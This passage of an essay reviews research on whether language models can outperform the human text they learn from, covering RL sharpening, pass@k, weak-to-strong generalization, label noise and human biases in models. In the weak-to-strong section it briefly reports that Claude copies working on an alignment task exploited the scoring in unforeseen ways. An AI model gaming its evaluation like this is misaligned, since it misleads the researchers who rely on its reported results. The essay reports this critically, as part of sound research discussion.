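If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely solutions more likely, it should be possible to get a similar improvement by sampling differently from the base model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by raising the probability of each complete text $x$ to a power $\alpha$ above 1:

$$p_\alpha(x)\propto p(x)^\alpha.$$

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of one token at a time. In the earlier arithmetic question, 60% of writers begin with "About" and split equally among three wrong numbers, while 40% begin with "Exactly" and give the right one. At a temperature of 0.5, the model begins with "About", and so gets the answer wrong, 69% of the time. With $\alpha=2$, the right answer has a weight of $0.4^2=0.16$ and the three wrong ones together have $3\times 0.2^2=0.12$, so the model is right 57%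 of the time.

Nobody can compute these weights for all possible texts. Karan and Du's program therefore picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the result based on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions. Repeating this many times approximates sampling from the sharpened probabilities. The method uses much more computation than ordinary sampling but needs no training or answer key. It nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Unlike reinforcement learning, it also kept the variety in answers that lets a model solve more problems when it gets many attempts.

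The base model therefore already had a good part of the ability that GRPO appeared to add on these tests. Consistent with this, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improves arithmetic by changing the final output probabilities, while the network's internal representation of reasoning errors stays much the same.

Sharpening, like a lower temperature, favours whatever answer is already most likely, so it can't correct an error that most of the sources share. Reinforcement learning can correct such an error because the program checks answers against a key, and training can then make the right answer more frequent. This is possible even if training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already produce.

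### Does longer or better training add abilities?

Several replies argue that Yue and colleagues' measure hides new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the rate at which pass@$k$ rises with $p$:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%, so further training on the problem can't raise that score. The training still concentrates the model's probability on a few solutions, and rarer ones disappear. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

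When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, it solved more problems on difficult tests within 256 attempts than the base model did. GRPO would have learned nothing from those problems, but their version made the failed attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for other approaches. They also found that ordinary training enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%.

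A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems occasionally. The gains from Chen and colleagues' best method are also small. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. On the other three tests, its score was within half a point of the base model's.

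Cai and colleagues achieved more, raising pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. However, before each of three rounds of training, a teacher model wrote solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve. The new solutions may therefore have come from the teacher, and Yue and colleagues already accepted that a teacher can add abilities.

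Bansal and colleagues instead blame the loss of variety on training the model on written solutions before reinforcement learning. Pass@32 fell only when they included that step. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to their base model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found a loss of variety. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and the base model might have caught up after more. Their model was also small and was trained on relatively little text, which may have left it more to learn.

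Longer training can produce large gains. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports improvements ranging from 13.9% in programming to 54.8% on logic puzzles after prolonged reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Before that training, the model had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. But a higher score doesn't by itself show whether training created an ability or made an existing one more reliable, as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out.

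*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) challenges the view that reinforcement learning only selects among existing behaviours. When rewarded for partly correct output, a model that had produced a target sentence about 0.5% of the time learned to produce it nearly 50% of the time, whereas all-or-nothing rewards had failed. This is useful evidence about how to train models, but weak evidence of a new ability, because at 0.5% per attempt the base model already had about a 72% chance of producing the sentence at least once in 256 attempts.

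### Combining skills

Invented tasks give clearer results because researchers can control which skills a model has practised. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying both in that order turns 48213 into 12134. Three small language models learned each operation almost perfectly on its own, but they solved none of 150 problems that required two to four operations in sequence, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

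Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the three models. The third, Gemma-3-1B, averaged 48% with one attempt. Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems by itself before reinforcement learning, which was enough for the training to start working. One of the others, Qwen3-1.7B, also improved after seeing 100 worked examples of combined operations.

| Qwen3-1.7B after 100 worked examples | One attempt | 64 attempts |
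|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6% | 18% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 48% |

Here reinforcement learning considerably increased the number of problems the model could solve, even when it was allowed many attempts at each. But the training needed a few successes to build on. *Select and Improve* (2026) agrees that the model first needs some examples that combine the skills. It notes that this conflicts with an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues, in which models practised two functions only separately and then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. Qu's results for Gemma suggest one way to reconcile the two findings, since a model may occasionally combine skills by chance without anyone noticing.

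Once a model can combine skills, it can extend them to larger problems than those it trained on. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on a number puzzle could also solve larger puzzles and ones whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. However, *OMEGA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy, even after reinforcement learning, on mathematics problems that required a new kind of strategy.

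Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on the base model. If the base model already solves a problem occasionally, training makes it do so reliably. If it has the separate skills but can't combine them, training may teach it to, provided some attempts succeed. If it lacks one of the skills, the developers usually have to supply it first. This seems the best reading of the conflicting results, although Qu's evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks.

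### Which training deserves the credit?

When a current model beats specialists, its score alone doesn't show how much of its ability came from predicting human text. The source is clearer for BrainBench, the neuroscience test, because base models did better on it than versions with later training. The models that slightly outscored human experts on SciPredict were assistants, so their scores reflect both what they learned from text and what instruction tuning and reinforcement learning added.

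An obvious check is to give the base version the same questions, with many attempts at each. But companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, and the label "base" has become less informative. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, recommends testing such models with many attempts and calls this especially informative "after the reasoning stage". A model that has completed such a stage has probably learned from more than ordinary human writing, even if its developers still call it a base model. So when a base model solves a hard problem once in 256 attempts, the solution may come from an earlier model's reasoning rather than from human writing.

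*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a model shows a new behaviour after reinforcement learning, researchers usually can't tell whether the behaviour was absent before, rare, or already present in the original training text. The study therefore trains a transformer from scratch on controlled data. This makes the source of a behaviour clear, but the model is much simpler than the ones that compete with specialists.

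### Is the question about pure predictors academic?

A LessWrong user who reviewed Yudkowsky's post thinks it was already "academic in 2024" to ask what a model trained only to predict human text could do, because developers also use synthetic data, human feedback and other techniques. The reviewer still considers the question a useful exercise before harder ones. Developments since then support the view that the question is academic, since no leading assistant is trained only to predict human text.

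But the results on reinforcement learning also count against it, because later training depends on what the model has already learned from prediction. Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens of text, much of it mathematical, to the original training substantially increased the later gain from reinforcement learning on MATH. Making the model four times larger raised its starting score but not the gain. Qu cites work by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that models improved less under the same reinforcement learning if they lacked habits such as checking results and backtracking from dead ends. Polished writing tends to omit these habits, and further training on text that showed them made a large difference.

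Reinforcement learning of this kind also requires a way to check answers. A program can verify a sum or test software by running it, but it can't verify a historian's explanation of why a war began. People can rate such explanations, but a model trained on their ratings is rewarded for writing what they already find convincing. In subjects like this, a model's chance of being more accurate than its sources still depends heavily on what it learned by predicting their text.

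## Does a network learn human mistakes less readily than human knowledge?

A pupil who has seen only 58 − 23 = 35 and 79 − 46 = 33 could have learned either of two rules. One is ordinary subtraction. The other is to take the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Both rules fit these examples, but for 52 − 17 ordinary subtraction gives 35 and the mistaken rule gives 45. Which rule he follows depends on his inductive bias, his tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the same examples. A neural network also has an inductive bias, which comes from its design and from the way training adjusts its parameters.

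Many human mistakes come from how people see, remember and learn, and networks do these things differently. A mistake that comes naturally to people may therefore be harder for a network to learn than the truth. If so, a network trained on human text that contains both could learn the truth and not the mistake. This could remove even mistakes that most people share, which a majority vote would keep.

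### When the truth is the simpler pattern

Reno is further west than Los Angeles, but people often assume the opposite because California is west of Nevada. Suppose a network has to predict text that mentions distances and directions between 1,000 American cities. There are 499,500 pairs of cities, but 2,000 numbers, a latitude and a longitude for each city, are enough to work out the distance and direction for every pair. Treutlein and colleagues' experiment with distances from Paris suggests that a language model can learn something like these coordinates. Once the network has learned them, it needs nothing more to predict the true statements about Reno's location, but it has to learn the false ones separately as exceptions.

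However, the mistake also follows from the short rule of judging a city's position by its state's. A network that had learned this rule but no map would make the same mistake as people. The pupil's subtraction rule may even be simpler for a network than the correct one, because it treats each column separately, without borrowing. So we can't assume that the truth is the simpler pattern just because the learner isn't human.

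Even where the truth is simpler, a flexible enough network with unlimited data and training time would learn to make the writers' mistakes as often as they did. The argument therefore requires the data, the training time or the network's capacity to run out before the network learns those mistakes.

A network can answer correctly even if it has partly learned a human mistake. Suppose 60% of writers say that Los Angeles is further west than Reno, but the network gives that answer a probability of only 45%. At a temperature near zero, it answers "Reno" every time, whereas a perfect copy of the writers would answer "Los Angeles".

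### Networks trained on wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how well networks learn from data that are mostly wrong. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added $\alpha$ images with labels chosen at random from the $m$ possible ones. A random label is sometimes right by chance, so the shares of right labels and of each wrong label are

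$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}+\frac{\alpha}{m(1+\alpha)}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\alpha}{m(1+\alpha)}.$$

With ten digits and $\alpha=100$, these are 10.9% and 9.9%. The best network still recognized 91% of new images.

The right label was the most common one, so this result is partly the same effect as a vote. But each image appeared about 101 times, with about 11 right labels and 10 of each wrong one. These counts vary by about three through chance alone, so a vote among one image's own labels would find the right digit only about one time in six. To reach 91%, the network must have combined evidence from many images that look alike. Its tendency to learn patterns that many images share is an inductive bias, and here it improved accuracy considerably.

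Rolnick and colleagues suggest that random labels push the network's parameters in different directions, so their effects roughly cancel out, while correct labels push them in the same direction. Learning from such noisy labels takes a lot of data. With 10 random labels for each correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy. With 50, it needed about 10,000, or roughly half a million labels in total.

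Shared human mistakes also push the network in the same direction, so they don't cancel out like this. In another experiment, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong labels more common than others. The network stayed accurate until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one, so its inductive bias gave little protection beyond that point.

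The mistakes in this test were still simpler than human ones. The wrong label depended only on which digit the image showed, not on how someone had written it. A person might mislabel only the 4s whose tops are nearly closed. A network could learn that pattern and make the same mistake on new images.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

With enough training, networks can also learn mistakes that follow no pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) assigned random labels to all the training photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. One network learned the random labels perfectly, then scored 9.78% on new photographs, about the same as guessing. The same network scored 85.75% when trained on the true labels. Networks also fitted the training set perfectly when only some of the labels were wrong, and their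 accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose.

Learning random labels took many passes through the data, so a network that trains for less time may learn mainly the regular patterns. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found evidence for this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a network on the same data 100 times, from different starting parameters, and stopped each run after one pass. With real images, the network got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When random noise replaced the images, the examples differed no more than chance would produce. The network was evidently learning patterns that some real images fit better than others, which it couldn't do with noise.

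The simplest mathematical case shows why the order matters. If a linear model learns in very small steps, the share of a pattern that it has learned after training time $t$ is

$$1-e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is larger for patterns that account for more of the variation in the data. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 for a correct rule and 0.05 for a mistake. At $t=3$, the model has learned 95% of the rule and 14% of the mistake. At $t=60$, it has learned practically all of the rule and 95% of the mistake. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes a similar result for linear models with many layers, which also memorize noise late in training.

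Developers usually train large language models on most of their text only once or a few times, which makes a model less likely to memorize a slip that occurs on a single page. But a popular misconception occurs on thousands of pages, so the model has many chances to learn it even in one pass through the web.

Limiting a network's capacity seems less useful than limiting its training. On MNIST data mixed with noise, Arpit and colleagues needed larger networks to get the best results on new images. They suggest that a larger network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned about the digits. Rolnick and colleagues also found that larger networks were less affected by wrong labels. So a larger model may learn more human mistakes and still learn more of the truth.

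Later work supports the idea that the two can coexist. The networks in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) learned entirely random labels while the training program kept altering the images, a standard method called data augmentation. Only the last layers fitted the random labels, while the earlier ones learned features useful for recognizing images. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) investigates whether some layers of a network trained on shuffled labels can identify the true classes better than its answers do. Jiao and colleagues similarly found that the chess model Maia-2 usually represented a threat even when it predicted that a weak player would overlook it.

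According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that have perfectly memorized the same random labels can give substantially different answers on new images. Memorizing arbitrary mistakes doesn't teach networks a common rule for new cases. But many human mistakes do follow a rule. A network that has learned a pupil's mistaken rule for arithmetic can apply it to sums that nobody has written down.

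### A strong student with a weak teacher

Random labels are a poor substitute for the mistakes of someone who partly understands a subject. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied more realistic mistakes in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by having small language models teach larger ones. Starting with base models from the GPT-4 family, they trained a small model on the true answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on these labels, errors included. They also trained another copy of the larger model on the true answers to see how well it could do.

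Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with true answers}-\text{teacher's score}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on true answers 80%, the PGR is 50%. At 0%, the student is no better than its teacher, and at 100% the teacher's errors have not lowered the student's score.

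| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest teachers, and over 40% for some teachers and students close in size | PGR falls |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | PGR stays roughly constant or rises |

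The students nearly always outperformed their teachers, although the training did not indicate which labels were wrong. They could do this because they had already learned a good deal about the tasks from predicting text, and the teachers' labels mainly had to show them which task to do.

The students also copied some of their teachers' errors. A student's rate of agreement with its teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which would be impossible if the student agreed only where the teacher was right. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had gone through all the labels once. On the yes-or-no questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points. Burns and colleagues describe this as cheating because finding that moment requires the true answers.

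The best evidence for the argument from inductive bias is that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, even though the larger students had more capacity to learn those errors and were trained to imitate the teacher in the same way. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting the errors of a smaller one, at least with limited data. With unlimited data, they expect ordinary training to produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

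Even after a student model had learned from faulty labels, it contained better information than its answers showed. A simple classifier was trained on true answers to predict the answer from a model's final internal state. Its accuracy averaged 72% before the model learned from its weak teacher and 78% afterwards. The students' own answers were noticeably less accurate than that 78%.

### Which errors does a student copy?

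Burns and colleagues also created sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of errors. In one test, a simple classifier, the student, learned from a teacher that used only some of the features available to the student. The student could easily reproduce the teacher's errors, and it hardly outperformed the teacher. When the researchers replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

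In another set of labels, all the errors were on the longest questions. A language model learned this pattern much faster than it learned a weak model's natural errors, because the pattern is simple, even though it has nothing to do with the subject of the questions.

In the most extreme test, each question had an added sentence giving the teacher's answer, so the student could imitate the teacher by copying it. The average PGR fell from about 20% on the original questions to 0.2%. The student had kept its knowledge but learned to give the teacher's answer instead.

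A serious problem with applying these results to human mistakes is that the students had never trained specifically to predict what smaller models would say, whereas language models train on an enormous amount of text by people. Language models may therefore copy human mistakes much more easily. Burns and colleagues mention this difference and suggest using children as teachers in a future test. They acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic for models that are very good at predicting people.

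The students had also learned, in their original training, from text by people who understood the tasks better than the teacher did, so outperforming the teacher didn't mean outperforming those people. To reduce this problem, Burns and colleagues used an older image-recognition network, AlexNet, to label photographs for a student that had previously learned only from unlabelled images. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and a student trained on true labels 74.9%. So a student can outperform its teacher without having seen better labels from someone else, although the unlabelled images gave it information that the teacher's labels lacked.

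### Theory and tests since 2025

Several later papers examine when disagreement between a student and its teacher makes the student more accurate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic relation as

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}}\le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}}-(\text{Misfit}-\epsilon).$$

The misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. The formula guarantees an improvement only if the misfit is larger than the remaining term $\epsilon$. A student can also disagree with its teacher where the teacher is right, so disagreement alone doesn't guarantee an improvement.

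In practice, student models that differ more from their teachers do seem to gain more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found this relationship across 12 pairs of models, in which strong students learned from weaker teachers. The students scored 75.1% beforehand and 82.5% afterward, while the teachers scored 79.2%. The paper attributes part of the gain to knowledge that the teachers had and the students lacked, so it didn't come only from ignoring the teachers' mistakes.

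*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that, in simple models, a student can outperform its teacher if the student's preferences among possible solutions suit the task better. This is close to the argument about human mistakes, but it doesn't establish whether a language model's preferences suit a particular subject better than people's do. The paper also shows that a student can learn easy features from its teacher and use its earlier training for harder ones that the teacher can't capture.

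Without such earlier training, the student is more limited. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses a student that learns the true pattern before it learns the variations that come from the teacher's limited size. If training stops between these two stages, the student can be far more accurate than its teacher. But if the teacher cannot represent part of the true pattern, the student cannot recover that part, and stopping early improves the result by at most a constant factor.

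How long the student trains matters in other models too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with abundant data, a student can fit all the correctly labelled examples early in training. In the paper's experiments, accuracy then often fell to the teacher's level or below. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends against training too much on a weak teacher's labels, and finds that the student's accuracy depends heavily on how good the teacher is.

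Better training methods can reduce the copying. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. For the weakest teacher and largest student, this raised the PGR on the yes-or-no questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 23%. Copies of the language model Claude then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 97%.

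That result may not apply widely. Anthropic reports that the copies of Claude sometimes exploited the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't foreseen. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. All these methods are also used in later training. When a model first learns to predict web text, its loss has no term that encourages it to contradict the writers.

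### Mistakes that people don't make

A learner with a different inductive bias may avoid some human mistakes, but it is likely to make mistakes of its own. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues traced several of these to the task of predicting the next word. One test used rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. "I ate the cake" becomes "V ngr gur pnxr", and "I ate the lake" becomes "V ngr gur ynxr". Someone who looks up each letter in a table should find both sentences about equally easy to decode. A language model is also influenced by which words people are likely to write, so it may answer "cake" when the cipher text decodes to "lake".

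GPT-4 decoded rot-13, a simple cipher, correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely piece of text, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The expectations that help a model predict ordinary text made it less accurate at a task where they should not have mattered. McCoy and colleagues add that it is remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode rot-13 at all.

A 2024 follow-up study tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Training o1 to reason had reduced the problem. The model did much better than earlier ones in many cases, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the answer was likely, and it wrote less reasoning before reaching such answers.

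A preference for simple patterns can also make a network miss things that are true. Nearly all mammals give birth to live young, but the platypus lays eggs. If the training text mentions this only once, a network has no obvious way to tell it from a mistake. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) summarizes a theory that such cases are common, and that a network has to memorize many single examples to get them right. Stopping training early to avoid learning people's mistakes would then also prevent the network from learning some of what they know.

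Networks also need far more text than people do. Llama 3 trained on roughly 150,000 times as much as a child encounters by the age of 12. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on Gwern.net, considers several explanations. One is that children also learn from an enormous amount of sight, sound and touch. The essay objects that most of this input is repetitive, and that blind and deaf people often have normal reasoning ability. Another is that children choose what to learn from, but their choices are often repetitive too, such as watching the same video hundreds of times.

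The difference may not be a fixed property of neural networks. The essay points out that they seem about as efficient as people in some narrower comparisons, such as learning from a few examples in the prompt. Larger networks also learn more from each example. A model can memorize whole pages after training on them once, which people can rarely do, so poor memory doesn't explain why it needs so much text. The essay suggests that people remember less but generalize better.

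This affects which mistakes a model can avoid. Someone who believes that Los Angeles is west of Reno may change her mind after looking at a map once, because she understands that the map shows which city is further west. A model may memorize a page that gives both longitudes and still generate the claim that Los Angeles is further west, because that claim appeared far more often in its training data and the model has not connected it with the longitudes.

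## Which human mistakes do language models still copy?

Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. This mistake is widely shared and easy to learn, and it didn't come from a long calculation that a network could shorten, so none of the three arguments for outperformance suggests that a model would avoid it. Those arguments apply only to mistakes that are random, confined to some of the writers, or hard for a network to learn.

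The table shows what each argument predicts for five kinds of mistake.

| Kind of mistake | Choosing the most likely answer | Predicting slow thought in one pass | Learning differently from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, such as a misread digit | Removes it | Makes no difference | Removes it if it follows no pattern |
| Gap in knowledge | Removes it if different people lack different facts | Can't supply the missing fact | Removes it only if the fact follows from a pattern the network has learned |
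| Popular misconception | Keeps it and makes it more frequent | Makes no difference | Keeps it if it is common and simple |
| Reasoning bias | Keeps it if most people share it | Removes it if training finds a quick, correct method | Removes it if the correct method is easier for a network to learn |
| Failure under time pressure | Removes it if people fail in different ways | Removes it if training finds a quick, correct method | Makes no clear prediction |

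Misconceptions and reasoning biases are the likeliest to survive, and researchers have tested both.

### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, the largest GPT-3, a base model, answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely in the model's training text. They ran the models at a temperature of zero and counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" was true but uninformative.

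| Who answered | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37% | 14% | 59% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 32% | 19% | 67% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 24% | 19% | 76% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20% | 18% | 79% |
| The same, with a prompt that encourages true answers | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| The same, with a prompt that encourages false answers | 13% | 11% | 87% |
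| One person with internet access | 94% | 87% | 6% |

The best-known result is that larger models were less truthful, with the share of truthful answers falling from 37% for the smallest GPT-3 to 20% for the largest. Most of that drop came from the smallest model's uninformative answers, which counted as truthful and which the largest model rarely gave. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid the question, so size did make the misconceptions more likely.

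Lin and colleagues dropped some questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which lowered its score. This filtering doesn't explain why larger models did worse, because the same trend appeared on the 380 questions they hadn't filtered this way and in another family of models not used in the filtering. When the researchers changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the problem was evidently the misconceptions rather than the form of the questions.

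We can't conclude from the table that GPT-3 did worse than its sources. The one human participant could look things up, and nobody knows how often the writers of GPT-3's training text would have given false answers to these questions.

Several models released soon afterwards scored higher, and among the largest of them, truthfulness rose with size again. Anthropic had trained one of these models to answer as if it had read a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that step, larger versions of the model were less truthful, as with GPT-3, so the added training removed some of the copying of human mistakes. Another model, Gopher, learned from text that its developers had filtered more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources. Better sources can therefore reduce misconceptions without any change to the training task.

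TruthfulQA is no longer a good test of current models. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the benchmark has leaked into training data, so a model may have memorized the answers.

Newer tests of misconceptions give conflicting results. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four assistants 50 statements such as "We only use 10% of our brains." Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Llama 4 each endorsed 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 endorsed 22%, and GPT-4o endorsed 24%. Human endorsement rates were 63% and 51% in two sets of results for the same myths, and 43% in an older survey of 829 people.

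These assistants don't repeat the myths as often as people believe them, but the reason may have little to do with how networks learn. Models learn from what people write, and many people who write about the 10% claim do so to refute it. A belief that most people hold can therefore be a minority view in print. Koopman and Zuccon mention this possibility but can't check it, because the companies don't disclose their training data. Their test also contains no true statements, so a model that tends to answer "false" would score well for that reason alone.

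Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, report the opposite result for autism. They put 28 true and false statements to 178 people in Spain and to versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from May 2025. They give error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models. However, their results for individual statements imply that people were wrong only about 24% of the time, even counting every failure to agree with a true statement as an error. The published 36.2% is much closer to how often people agreed with a statement, whether true or false, which was about 37%. If the models' 44.8% is a rate of agreement, it doesn't measure errors. The paper doesn't give the models' answers to each statement, so this can't be checked, and its conclusion deserves little weight.

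### Biases in reasoning

The argument "All mammals can walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales can walk" has a false conclusion that follows from its premises. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues in which people showed what psychologists call belief bias. They tended to reject arguments like this as illogical and to accept illogical ones whose conclusions they believed.

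*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and models on three kinds of problem. Both had the same bias: they reasoned better when the logic agreed with what is true in the world. The effect was minor for simple inferences and strong for arguments like the one about whales. The hardest problem was the Wason selection task, in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. The models were generally more accurate than people on this task, but they also showed the bias more strongly.

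Belief bias has not gone away. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites a study in which models preferred plausible conclusions whether or not they followed, and another that found similar effects in further kinds of logic. In 2026, a competition called SemEval included a task on this bias. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), it used 960 arguments, balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the combined score as

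$$\frac{\text{Acc}}{1+\ln(1+\text{CE})},$$

where Acc is accuracy and CE, the content effect, measures how much accuracy depends on whether the argument is valid and whether it is plausible. A system that judges only the logic has a content effect of zero and keeps its full accuracy. Both of these entries combined a language model with formal logic software, so their developers apparently didn't trust the model alone.

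Models have improved more clearly on a bias in judging probabilities. After reading about a shy man who loves books, many people think he is more likely to be a salesman who writes poetry than to be a salesman. He can't be, because every salesman who writes poetry is a salesman. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes that GPT-3 made this mistake on the best-known problem of this kind. It also cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues, in which GPT-5 made the mistake 18.8% of the time and people made it 58.5% of the time.

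Anchoring has proved more persistent. People who are first asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 500 kilometres give estimates of its length that are closer to 500. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* summarizes three studies of this effect in language models. Two from 2025 found less anchoring in reasoning models, but one from 2026 found it in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the number.

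*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found anchoring in all ten of the recent models it tested with search tools. On the paper's scale, the effect ranged from 7.6 for GLM-5 to 66.0 for MiniMax M2.5. Stronger models weren't reliably less biased. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 26.0, while its smaller, older Haiku 4.5 scored 21.3. In what the paper calls a passive condition, nine of the ten models showed practically no effect, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the set-up.

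A model may learn anchoring without copying it from people. In ordinary text, a number that appears just before an estimate is usually relevant to it, so training on prediction rewards a model for using that number. Using the number is reasonable if it comes from a good source, so *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* presents the same number sometimes as random and sometimes as reliable.

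*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven language models released since 2025 on six human biases. All seven showed anchoring in the same direction as people, but four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way. The lean was firmest for framing, the bias that makes people judge an operation more favourably when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. A model that had only absorbed people's framing bias wouldn't reverse it. The paper argues that a chance selection of test questions wouldn't produce the same reversal in every model. But it used only five questions per bias, and models with similar training may react to a question in similar ways, so the seven results can't be treated as independent.

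Later training could have caused the reversal, since developers may have overcorrected a bias in the base models. It can also make biases more visible. *Instructed to Bias* found biases emerging in instruction-tuned models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tried to separate the causes of 32 biases. It fine-tuned the same base models several times with different random seeds to measure the effect of chance, then compared the influence of the instruction data with that of the original training. It concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them. The two findings are compatible, because a base model may contain a tendency that becomes noticeable only when the model learns to answer questions directly.

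### Does it help to ask for an expert's answer?

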